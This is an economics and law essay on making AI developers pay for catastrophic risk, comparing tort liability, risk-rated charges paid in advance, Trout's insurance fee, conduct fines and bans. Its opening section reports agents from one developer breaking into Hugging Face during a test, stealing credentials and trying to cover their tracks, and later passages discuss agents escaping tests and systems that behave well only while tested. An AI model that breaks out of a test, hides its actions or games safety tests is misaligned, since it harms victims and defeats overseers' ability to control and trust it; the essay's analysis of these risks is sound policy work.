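*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported the first suit on the day LASST filed it. According to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*, LASST's own injury is that it had to divert staff and money to explain the incident to regulators and the public. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* notes that Hugging Face is not involved in the suit. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) describes the Florida suit and predicts that other states will consider similar ones. When California sued in mid-November, no court had yet tested its allegations.

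None of these suits resembles Weil's proposal, in which injured people would collect damages based on what might have happened. The California penalties could be tiny, depending on how a court counts violations. The state says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If each loss of control counted as one violation, two defendants would owe about $400,000 in total. If a court counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed, the total would be $88 million.

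Hanson's rule would produce a larger sum. The agents had a wide range of abilities, stole credentials and tried to cover their tracks, so the incident arguably meets four conditions. With the earlier invented values of M and F, and an invented $1 million of harm, OpenAI would owe $162 million. If a court also found that OpenAI had monitored the agents negligently, the company would owe $486 million.

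The malice requirement would be a problem for any claim to punitive damages. Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Recklessness might be easier to show, since LASST alleges that OpenAI switched off safeguards for the tests and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. Strict liability would be uncertain too. Porcaro supports it for advanced AI but acknowledges that courts have usually applied it to activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, whereas these agents took data. He also points out that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. If a developer doesn't know that its system caused an accident, the victim may never find out whom to sue.

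OpenAI did change its behaviour before any court ordered it to pay. It says that it slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Bad publicity may explain part of this. Ramakrishnan quotes a finding that the damage a lawsuit does to a company's reputation often deters it more than the money. But a company that worries about its reputation is also tempted to prevent visible accidents first. OpenAI's announced fixes included more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and closer monitoring. These should reduce the danger from an agent that tries to escape during a test, but they would do less about a system that behaves well until its developer releases it.

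### How central should tort law be?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, should have an "important, albeit subsidiary" role in governing advanced AI. If they had to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably choose regulation. They point out that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms, that cases can last years and usually end in a settlement that creates no precedent, and that victims may not be able to trace an injury to a particular AI system. They also worry that strict liability would discourage useful products, because a developer would pay for all the harm its systems cause while other people enjoyed many of the benefits.

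They still want tort law as a supplement. It already applies to AI companies without a new statute, it can adapt to dangers that regulators didn't foresee, and an industry may find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than a single agency.

Weil wants liability to be the main policy, with others covering what it misses. He argues that a regulator can require existing precautions, but a developer that expects to pay for the risk has a reason to invent better ones. If AI has wide benefits, he would subsidise them directly and still make developers pay for the harm. He responds to the complaint that courts are slow by asking legislatures to set out the liability rules in advance.

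The two positions partly overlap. Weil accepts that liability cannot handle election interference, AI projects run by governments, or catastrophes that come without warning shots, and he would consider a system of government approval if warning shots turned out to be unlikely. Van der Merwe and colleagues are open to legislation on damages above the victim's loss when a company takes especially large risks.

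For catastrophes that nobody could pay for, van der Merwe and colleagues make the stronger case about existing law, which gives developers almost no reason to worry about the difference between a small accident and a near miss. Weil's reforms could change that, but only if legislatures passed them, and tort law would then lose the advantage of not needing new legislation. A legislature willing to make developers pay for the estimated risk of extinction after a near miss could also charge them for that risk before they train the system.

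## How would a charge paid in advance deter, and how large would it be?

A charge paid in advance can make a developer more careful only if it meets three requirements. The developer has to pay before the catastrophe could happen, because nobody can collect the money afterwards. The government has to keep the payment whether or not a catastrophe follows, because a refund paid only if the world survives gives no new reason for caution to owners who would die in the catastrophe. The charge has to fall as the measured risk falls, or the developer will pay the same however it behaves.

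The government could still return money for other reasons. Suppose a developer pays a charge based on a pessimistic early estimate of risk, and later tests show that its system is ten times safer than estimated. A 90% rebate would reward the developer for that result, and its owners would still be alive to benefit.

### A charge equal to the expected harm

A corrective tax meets all three requirements if the government collects it before training and sets it equal to the expected harm. In the earlier symbols, the tax is p(x)H, which is the chance of catastrophe that remains after the developer spends x on care, multiplied by the harm. The developer then minimises

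x + p(x)H,

which is the same sum that society wants to keep as low as possible. Under liability, a developer with too little money replaced H with whatever it could lose. That can't happen here, because a company that cannot pay the charge cannot train the system.

In the worked example, extinction is an $80 quadrillion loss, a careless developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it, and each $230 million spent on care cuts the remaining risk by 90%. The table compares a flat levy of $100 million with a risk-rated charge, which falls as the risk falls.

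| Spending on care | Remaining chance of extinction | Risk-rated charge | Total cost with the risk-rated charge | Total cost with a flat $100 million levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion | $80 trillion | $100 million |
| $230 million | 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $8 trillion | $330 million |
| $1.13 billion | 1 in 80 million | $1 billion | $2.13 billion | $1.23 billion |
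| $1.36 billion | 1 in 800 million | $100 million | $1.46 billion | $1.46 billion |
| $1.59 billion | 1 in 8 billion | $10 million | $1.60 billion | $1.69 billion |

Under the risk-rated charge, a developer that has already spent $1.13 billion on care can cut its charge by $900 million by spending another $230 million. A further $230 million would cut the charge by only $90 million, so the developer stops at $1.36 billion, which is the right amount. With the remaining charge of $100 million, the developer trains the system only if it expects to earn more than $1.46 billion.

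Heavy damages after a near miss could produce the same level of care as the charge, but a developer with $20 billion would respond to them only if the chance of a near miss was at least 7.3%. The charge deters even if no accident happens. It also deters owners who don't believe in the danger, because they pay according to the government's estimate of the risk, not their own. A developer can't avoid the charge by arguing that a rival would have taken the same gamble, since each company pays for its own system.

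But a rival in a country without the charge pays nothing, so the work may move there. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, Faivre and Cen (2026) consider this a particular danger for taxes tied to a location, because AI companies can shift their training and reported profits abroad.

### Charges that ignore care

With the flat levy, the developer's cheapest choice is to spend nothing on care. The government still collects $100 million, the same amount a careful developer would pay under the risk-rated charge, but the risk of extinction is 800,000 times as high. Owners who would have spent $230 million to protect their own lives and fortunes will still spend it, but the levy gives them no reason to spend more.

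A flat levy does reduce the number of projects. A company that expects to earn less than $100 million from a system will drop it, and if the levy stopped a tenth of all equally dangerous projects, the total risk would fall by about a tenth. That could be useful if nobody knew how to make the systems safer. But the levy stops the least profitable projects, which may not be the most dangerous. Companies might also combine several small training runs into one large one if they owed the levy for each run.

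The US government has charged an industry this way before, when it agreed to cover part of the cost of nuclear accidents and charged each plant a fee in return. Trout explains that the fee was the plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number. Two plants of the same size therefore paid the same, even if one had better-trained staff and had its pipes inspected twice as often. As Trout points out, the fee could have influenced only the safety decision of how powerful a plant to design, because an operator could do nothing to lower it after that.

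### How large would the charge be?

At $80 quadrillion for extinction, the charge is enormous even when the risk is small.

| Chance of causing extinction | Charge | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $80 billion | A substantial part of a year's revenue for the largest technology companies |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | About 7% of what the world produces in a year |
| 1 in 100 | $800 trillion | Between six and seven years of world output |

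The comparison assumes world output of roughly $120 trillion a year. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so any of them could pay $80 billion for a sufficiently profitable system. The start-ups have had much less revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $2 billion at the end of March 2025, so $80 billion would have been forty years of revenue at that rate. Its revenue has since grown many times over.

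Even a one-in-a-million risk makes some profitable projects not worth pursuing. In Weil's gamble, which carried that risk, the developer's expected profit was $50 billion, so an $80 billion charge would lead it to turn the project down.

Whether a larger charge amounts to a ban depends on how cheaply the developer can reduce the risk. The developer in the worked example faces a charge of $80 trillion if it does nothing, but it can cut that to $100 million by spending $1.36 billion on care, so the charge prevents only careless training. If no known precaution could reduce the risk below 1 in 10,000, the charge would be at least $8 trillion, which is more than any developer could raise. That would be a ban in practice until somebody found a way to make the system safer.

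A developer could borrow the money for a charge larger than its assets if investors expected its profits to be large enough to repay them. The government might be tempted to accept instalments instead, which would bring back the problem of injurers who cannot pay, this time before any catastrophe. A company with $100 billion that promised to pay $8 trillion over twenty years would know that it could never do so. Making its system ten times safer would reduce the debt to $800 billion, which it still couldn't pay, so the charge would give it no reason to make the improvement.

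A legal limit on the charge can do the same damage. Suppose lawmakers capped the charge at $1 billion, ten times what a careful developer would pay. Taking proper care would cost the developer $1.46 billion, including the charge, so it would save money by spending nothing on care and paying the maximum. In this example, any cap below $1.46 billion removes the incentive to take proper care.

Trout recommends capping ordinary liability for AI disasters, partly because insurance premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. Trout also expects that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful, because they can buy only so much extra safety. The worked example is some reason to doubt this. If its formula described a disaster that courts would survive, raising the cap from $200 billion to $2 trillion would lead a developer that could pay the higher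 amount to spend only another $230 million on care, but that would remove 90% of the remaining risk. Trout could still be right if the returns on real precautions diminish faster than they do in the formula.

### Counting future generations

The $80 quadrillion covers only people alive today. At the current birth rate, 130 billion more people would be born over the next thousand years, and valuing their lives at $10 million each would make extinction about 17 times as costly. The charge for a one-in-a-million risk would rise from $80 billion to about $1.4 trillion, which even the largest companies would struggle to pay.

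It would make much less difference to a developer that could reduce its risk cheaply. In the worked example, the right amount of care would rise from $1.36 billion to $1.64 billion, but the final charge would still be $100 million. Each dollar of care removes a fixed percentage of the charge, so once the charge has fallen to $100 million, another dollar of care saves only a dollar, however large the charge was at the start.

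The total also depends on discounting, which means giving harms less weight the further in the future they are. If births continued at 130 million a year indefinitely, future generations would add about $43 quadrillion to the cost of extinction at a discount rate of 3% a year, increasing it by roughly half. At a rate of 0.1%, they would add $1,300 quadrillion. On a person-affecting view, which gives no weight to people who will never exist, they would add nothing.

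*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much consumption a decision-maker who cares about everyone's welfare would give up to avoid the risk of extinction from AI. The share is substantial even in a version of the model where the long-run risk seems almost negligible. It is larger when the discount rate is low, and also when AI would make the economy grow faster, because extinction would then destroy a richer future.

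### Trout's fee

Trout proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program, in which developers would pay the government a fee for every large training run. In exchange, the government would cover disasters too big for insurers. That cover would be worthless after extinction, so for that risk the fee is simply a tax. The scheme has five steps:

1. A government agency decides which models are large enough to count. It measures their size by effective compute, which is the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are.
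2. A government department estimates how much harm each kind of disaster would do.
3. Every year or so, the government asks independent experts and the developers themselves how likely those disasters are. It might ask for the chance that a model trained with a given amount of compute will cause a particular disaster within a given period.
4. The answers determine a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey. A developer may train a new frontier model only if it took part in the last survey.
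5. The government spends some of the money on safety research that developers have also chosen to fund.

The survey can't pay experts according to whether their forecasts come true, because after an extinction nobody would be left to pay them. It has to score answers without anyone ever learning which is right. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. An answer earns more if it is more common than respondents predicted.

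Suppose the question is whether a system has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. On average, respondents predict that 20% of the group will say yes, but 35% do. "Yes" is therefore surprisingly common and scores ln(35/20), or about 0.56. Respondents predicted that 80% would say no, but only 65% did, so "no" scores ln(65/80), or about −0.21.

This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who privately believes the risk is high will usually expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, and so should answer "yes". Trout notes that honesty is the best strategy only if respondents believe that enough of the others will be honest too.

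Developers have a strong reason to lie about the risk. If a company faced an $80 billion fee and its answer made up 1% of the average, it could save $800 million by claiming there was no risk. Trout suggests that the government could offer a bigger reward for honesty or, much more cheaply, ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Developers could still agree to understate the risk for one another, but each would be better off breaking the agreement, because giving higher estimates would raise its competitors' fees.

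That could also tempt companies to exaggerate. Trout would draw the vast majority of respondents from independent experts, fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. Trout would also bar participants from running their own survey of experts just beforehand, because respondents would learn from it how the others were going to answer.

A company that had found a dangerous flaw could raise its estimate of the risk without describing the flaw, so developers would not have to reveal their secrets. Trout thinks this would be cheaper than relying on government inspectors, who would struggle to learn as much as the companies know. He adds that existing studies of the method fit the theory but that the method needs more testing.

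Honest answers can still be wrong. If nearly all the experts overlooked the same danger, the survey would reward them for agreeing with one another and the fee would be too low.

It is also unclear how much Trout's fee would reward care. He criticises the nuclear fees for depending only on power output, but recommends basing his own on effective compute. If experts estimated risk only by model size, two developers training models of the same size would pay the same, even if one was far more careful. Both would pay less in later years if safety research made such models less dangerous, but neither would get the full benefit of its own precautions. Trout does mention fees calculated for individual developers. To meet the third requirement, the survey would have to cover each developer's precautions as well as the size of its model.

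### Can anyone measure the risk in time?

Weil supports corrective taxes in general and used to campaign for a carbon tax. He told AXRP that AI is different because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whereas two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. He would want to tax "misalignment" (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) rather than AI in general, but he doesn't think anyone can measure how risky a system is beforehand. If someone could, he said, the government could simply decide whether to allow each system.

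Catastrophic risk from AI is hard to measure, and Faivre and Cen agree that estimates of it are inherently speculative. But Weil's punitive damages depend on such an estimate too. A jury would know how the system had failed, which would help it estimate the risk. But if a system caused extinction without a smaller accident first, no jury would ever hear the case, so the risk from such a system can only be estimated in advance.

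The estimate also doesn't have to be very accurate to make developers careful. Suppose the experts in the worked example always put the risk at a tenth of its true level. The developer would spend $1.13 billion on care instead of $1.36 billion. The remaining risk would be 1 in 80 million, ten times the best level but 80,000 times lower than with no care. If the experts always put the risk ten times too high, the developer would spend $1.59 billion, which is a little wasteful. In both cases the charge falls by 90% whenever the true risk does, so the developer still has a strong reason to reduce it.

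An estimate does more harm when it falls but the actual risk does not. Suppose the developer could spend $10 million to make its system pass safety tests and so cut the measured risk to a thousandth of its previous level, without making the system any safer. The developer would do that first and then spend only about $670 million on real precautions. The remaining chance of extinction would be about 1 in 800,000, a thousand times the best level. An AI system that behaved well only during tests could cause the same error even if its developer was honest.

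Large errors would also affect which systems developers train. If the errors were random, the systems whose risk experts had underestimated would have the lowest charges, so developers would be most likely to train them.

If training itself is dangerous, the charge has to come before training, when the risk is harder to measure because there is no system to test yet. One solution would be to charge developers twice. The government could base the first charge on the planned size of the system and the proposed precautions, then add a second before release or heavy internal use, based on tests. But if a system escaped during training, its developer would have paid only the first, cruder charge.

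Weil also argued that a good measurement of the risk would make the tax unnecessary. Some people do want governments to decide whether an AI system can be deployed, including Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. But knowing the risk is not enough to make that decision, because a one-in-a-million chance of extinction might be acceptable for a system that cured most cancers and unacceptable for a slightly better chatbot. Weil conceded that a tax might still be useful if the benefits were uncertain. The developer and its investors probably know more than a regulator about the likely profits, and they would pay an $80 billion charge only if they expected to earn more than that.

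Profits are an imperfect guide to benefits. A company might earn $100 billion by taking customers from a rival, or release something very useful and earn little from it. In those cases the charge would allow a project it should stop or stop one it should allow.

A charge also keeps rewarding developers for reducing the risk, whereas they gain nothing from going beyond what a permit requires. If the government allowed any system with less than a 1 in 100 million chance of causing extinction, the developer in the worked example would spend $1.15 billion on care and stop. The risk-rated charge at that level of risk would be $800 million, so a developer that had to pay it would spend $1.36 billion on care instead, which would cut the risk to an eighth of the permitted level.

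### What the money can buy

The charge would deter developers just as well if the government destroyed the money. To benefit anyone, though, the money would have to be used before the catastrophe, because extinction would leave no one to compensate. The government could pay people now for bearing the risk, but the $100 million from the careful developer would give each of the world's eight billion people about one cent.

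The same $100 million would achieve much more if the government spent it on prevention. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research in fiscal year 2026. Up to $10 million of that was for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the US government relies on to evaluate advanced AI. One careful developer's charge would exceed the institute's reported budget for AI research. The law would have to reserve the money for prevention, because tax revenue can otherwise be spent on anything, as Faivre and Cen note.

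Safety research is a good candidate for funding because developers have too little reason to pay for it themselves. If $1 billion of research made every precaution in the worked example twice as effective, each developer's total cost would fall from $1.46 billion to about $760 million, a saving of $700 million. No developer would pay for the research alone, but even two would gain by splitting the cost.

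Trout would encourage them to do so with a matching method called quadratic finance. To set a project's funding, it takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the total. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, of which $12 million would come from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. Projects that several developers find useful therefore get the most public money. The rules would have to stop a company from splitting its $4 million among four subsidiaries to collect the extra $12 million.

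The government must also not return the charge to whoever paid it. If each developer got 90% of its own payment back as a grant for work it would have done anyway, a $1 billion charge would cost it only $100 million, and its incentive to be careful would also shrink by 90%.

A charge that made developers careful would raise very little money. The developer in the worked example owes $80 trillion if it is careless and $100 million if it is careful, so a government that came to depend on the money would have a reason to tolerate some danger. Regulators would probably need a separate, steadier source of funding.

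### The levies on offer

Most of the AI taxes that politicians and companies proposed in 2025 and 2026 are meant to address job losses. The Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to bring in $1.8 trillion in 2026, compared with $404 billion from corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. Widespread unemployment would therefore greatly reduce US government revenue.

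*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would tax either the tokens a company's models process (small units of data, such as parts of words) or its revenue from AI. The tax would start at 2% of the tokens' value or 3% of the revenue, whichever raises more, and both rates would rise with unemployment. At 3%, a company with $50 billion in AI revenue would pay $1.5 billion a year. That is slightly more than the combined cost of proper care and the risk-rated charge in the worked example, but the company would pay the same however dangerous its systems were.

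Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports on the company's proposal to help pay for the jobs its AI replaces. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for a token tax at the point of sale and says governments could enforce it by building on existing ways of monitoring AI computing. Companies would owe these taxes only once customers used a model. That may be too late, because a model can do harm without any sale taking place, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

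Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger payment. A summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a one-time tax of 50% of a company's shares, which new AI companies would owe once they reached $200 million in annual AI sales. The percentage would be the same however safe a company was. The bill might still affect safety, because the commissioners managing the shares would have a duty to promote public safety.

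Other proposals would tax what AI consumes. Senator Elizabeth Warren would base a tax partly on the energy used by data centres, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists possible taxes on electricity, carbon emissions and the number of calculations a company performs. A tax on calculations comes closest to taxing danger, since larger models tend to be more capable, but it has the same weakness as the nuclear fees.

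Most proposals aimed directly at catastrophes rely on payment afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would impose strict liability. A proposal in Lawfare would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for damages that one of them could not pay, to give them a reason to monitor one another. Neither proposal would make anyone pay for causing extinction.

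AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Developers could pay this interest before any disaster, and safer developers could pay less. But investors would not demand extra interest for the risk of extinction, because they would lose everything in that case whether or not they had bought the bonds.

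New York has passed a law that makes AI developers pay before any harm occurs. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. They may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Because the charge depends on what the state spends on oversight, it will be tiny compared with the expected harm, and it does not fall when a developer reduces its risk.

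None of these taxes and fees is risk-rated. Faivre and Cen discuss a risk-rated tax, with discounts for AI systems that do well on safety tests, but warn that companies might learn to pass the tests without reducing the danger. They think taxes on unusually high profits may be suitable for catastrophic risks, but acknowledge that these would not put a price on any particular harm.

New York could make its charge risk-rated by having riskier developers pay a larger share of the total. The law already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But developers write those summaries themselves, and they would have a reason to understate the risks if a higher estimate meant a higher charge.

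## When do rules, fines for unsafe conduct or bans do better than a charge?

Instead of taxing AI developers to make them careful, governments can order particular precautions and fine developers who leave them out, require a licence, or ban an activity altogether. A government can apply all of these measures while courts still function and officials and the company's owners are still alive. Step 7 of the argument is therefore wrong as a general claim when it holds that none of them can supply the missing deterrent.

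### Fines for dangerous conduct

A fine for dangerous conduct is due when someone breaks a safety rule, even if nobody gets hurt, as with a speeding fine. *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation*, by the law professor Kyle Logue, explains why this works on companies that could never pay for the harm. In its example, each widget a company sells has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding and doing $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $100 per widget. A company with only $2 million expects to pay just $20 per widget in damages, so it will not spend $75 per widget on a safety device. But if a regulator orders it to fit the device and fines it $100 for every widget without one, fitting the device costs less than paying the fine.

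The fine only has to exceed what the company saves by breaking the rule, divided by the chance of getting caught, so it can be much smaller than the harm. In the worked example, a careless developer imposes $80 trillion of expected harm, but proper care costs only $1.36 billion. If the law required proper care and inspectors noticed every breach, a fine just above $1.36 billion would persuade even a developer with no other reason to be careful to comply. If they noticed half of all breaches, the fine would have to exceed $2.72 billion.

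Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which would be enough if the authorities caught at least 91% of breaches. American state penalties are much smaller. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove about 1,360 violations to have the same effect. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both state laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, so a developer with a weak plan could obey them in full.

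A licence gives the government a stronger threat, because a company that loses its licence loses its business. A developer that expected to earn $50 billion from a system would take proper care if it thought there was even a 3% chance of getting caught and losing it all.

Logue credits another law professor, Brian Galle, with a further argument for acting early. Managers may ignore a penalty that would come years after they leave the company, but would find it hard to ignore an order or a tax that applies now.

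Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* proposes an extreme version of the conduct fine, in which private bounty hunters would collect fines from people who develop new frontier models. It sets the fine at $1 million, far below the expected harm, arguing that talented people with other careers open to them would not accept even that. Bounty hunters could file again for each new period of work, perhaps every day, so that nobody could pay once and carry on. With daily filings, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would owe $1 billion a day. The scheme is in effect a ban enforced by informers, and like a flat levy, it gives researchers a reason to stop but not to make their systems safer.

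### Shavell's four determinants

Conduct fines can therefore deter, but someone has to decide which conduct to punish. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that determine whether a society should control a risk through liability or through safety rules:

- whether the injurer or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full
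- whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

When harm is irremediable, the party that causes it may be unable to pay for it or may escape a lawsuit. Both possibilities favour rules, most clearly in the case of extinction, after which nobody could sue or collect.

Liability draws on what a developer knows about its system only by giving the developer a reason to act on it. Developers usually understand their own systems better than officials do, which seems to be a reason to prefer liability, but a developer that will never have to pay may know exactly how dangerous its system is and do nothing.

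Liability is also cheaper to run for ordinary accidents, because courts act only when harm occurs, while inspectors must keep checking companies that never hurt anyone. For extinction, liability would cost nothing to run, but only because no court would ever hear a case, so the saving is no reason to prefer it.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models most of this mathematically. Injurers know how much harm they might do, but they may lack the money to pay for it or may never be sued. The regulator knows only the range of possible harms, so it has to set one standard of care for everyone. In a numerical example, accidents cause $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best standard without liability requires each injurer to spend $86.12 on care.

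| Injurer's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better method if the state uses only one | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, the best policy is to use both the standard and liability. The standard can be lower than $86.12 because the threat of damages leads the more dangerous injurers to spend more than the standard requires. In the last row, that threat is too weak to make anyone exceed the standard, so liability adds nothing. Shavell proves that regulation alone is best whenever injurers' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, and for extinction the chance of a lawsuit is zero.

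Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which companies can always pay but don't know how much care a court will demand under a negligence rule. If companies are only slightly unsure, they take too much care, because a little extra makes them much less likely to lose in court. If they are very unsure, they take too little. A safety standard can correct the second mistake, and it should normally be lower than the ideal level of care because liability will push companies to take more care than the standard requires. But when a successful lawsuit is impossible, the standard should be set at the ideal level. They suggest this may apply to new harms that people suspect could be catastrophic but do not yet understand.

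Lawmakers should set more demanding standards for preventing extinction than the ones that work well for ordinary products. A developer that meets a minimum standard for protecting customers' data still has a reason to do better, because its customers can sue over leaks. Nothing comparable would push it beyond a minimum standard for preventing extinction, except its owners' wish to stay alive and perhaps the threat of heavy damages for near misses.

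### What a regulator has to know

A uniform standard wastes money when developers pose different risks. Suppose half of all developers begin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction and half with a 1 in 100,000 chance, but a regulator cannot tell them apart. With the rest of the worked example unchanged, the regulator would make each developer spend about $1.29 billion. That is about $70 million too little for each of the more dangerous developers and about $390 million too much for each of the safer ones. Counting both spending and remaining risk, each pair of developers, one of each type, would cost society about $320 million more than if the regulator could set the right standard for each. This loss is tiny compared with the trillions in expected harm that the uniform standard prevents.

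The regulator's ignorance about precautions could be more serious. Logue points out that a regulator setting a charge needs to know only how much harm an activity does, while one setting a standard must also know what every precaution costs and how well it works. A developer facing a risk-rated charge would look for the cheapest precautions itself. A rule works best when nearly everyone should take the same precaution, and Logue's examples include sprinklers, seatbelts and a ban on metal-tipped lawn darts. Testing dangerous AI systems in isolation may be another such precaution, but there is much less agreement about how to train a system that reliably does what its developer intends.

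Sometimes, though, the regulator knows something that companies don't. In a second version of Shavell's model, the harm has one part that only the injurer knows and another that only the regulator knows. Injurers who underestimate the part they don't know take too little care, and if they underestimate it badly enough, regulation alone is best. An agency that collected incident reports from every AI company might have this kind of knowledge, since each company would see only its own near misses.

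### When a limit is better than a price

Shavell notes that a court can measure the harm before it sets damages, but a government that taxes an activity beforehand has to guess. Someone setting a safety standard also has to guess, so his comparison gives neither rules nor a charge paid in advance an advantage over the other.

According to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), the economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit on quantity is better than a price when marginal costs are relatively flat, because a small mistake in the price then causes a large mistake in the quantity.

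Suppose a government wants AI companies to use no more than 100 units of computing power a year for training, because the danger rises sharply beyond that (all the numbers are invented). It expects the hundredth unit to earn $10 million in profit, so it charges $10 million per unit. But every unit earns $1 million more than it expected. If each extra unit earns $200,000 less than the one before, the companies will stop at 105 units, but if it earns only $20,000 less, they will go on to 150. A legal limit of 100 would hold in both cases.

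The government could also overestimate profits. The charge would then stop companies short of 100 units, and some useful work would not get done. When the danger rises sharply, that is a much smaller mistake than letting companies go to 150 units.

This argument is strongest against a flat price per calculation. A risk-rated charge would rise as steeply as the danger, so companies would stop near 100 units even if their profits were higher than expected. But to set that charge, the government would have to know where the danger begins to rise, and then it could set the limit there instead. If it mistakenly put that point at 200 units, both the limit and the charge would fail.

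### Why it can pay to wait

People can reverse a decision to wait, unlike one that ends in extinction. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that being able to reverse a decision has a value of its own, now called option value. They studied the development of natural areas that nobody could restore afterwards. If better information is coming, leaving the area alone for now keeps both choices open, which is worth something even to a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk.

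Suppose an AI system would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If the expected harm is $80 billion, releasing the system today would be worth $20 billion on average. Now suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the system would cause extinction, and the delay would cost $5 billion. Waiting would then be worth about $95 billion. Even if the tests would detect only half of all fatal systems, waiting would be worth $55 billion. Releasing the system today would therefore be a mistake, even though its benefits exceed its expected harm.

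A developer with no rivals might wait voluntarily if it faced a risk-rated charge. It would expect to earn the whole $100 billion, and the charge would be $80 billion if it released the system now but almost nothing after a year of perfect tests. But for a developer that saw a 90% chance of a rival taking the market in the meantime, waiting would be worth only $9.5 billion, so it would pay the charge and release the system now for a profit of $20 billion. A temporary ban that applied to every company would remove the race to be first, which is one of the better reasons to prefer a ban to a charge.

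How long to wait before adopting a risky technology depends on how quickly people learn whether it is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors cannot give it up. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so the best plan in the model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later.

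In their example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. The disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower for more promising technology in this example because it would also do more damage if misused, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with all the growth still to come.

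In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore part of the damage. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this, but a single tax rate generally would not, since the sectors most dangerous for society may be the most attractive to companies. They find that temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors can help, and that combining a ban with a tax is generally better than using either alone.

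The exact figures are not a timetable for AI, because they come from what Acemoglu and Lensman call a simple example. They assume that society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology, but people might learn very little about the danger from stronger AI systems during twenty years without a disaster from weak ones. Guerreiro and colleagues report that Gans (2024) finds faster adoption can be justified if people learn mainly by using a technology and can reverse its adoption. Extinction is irreversible, so that argument applies only to the early stages, when people can still withdraw a system.

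### Testing before approval

Guerreiro and colleagues model a single developer that can release an AI system to everyone at once or test it first on a limited number of users. The developer is more optimistic about the system's safety than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic it is. A tax on actual harm fails because the developer expects to pay too little. A tax on expected harm works better because it uses the regulator's own estimate, but an optimistic developer still expects good test results and so tests on too many people. To correct for this, the regulator would need to know what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to reduce their tax.

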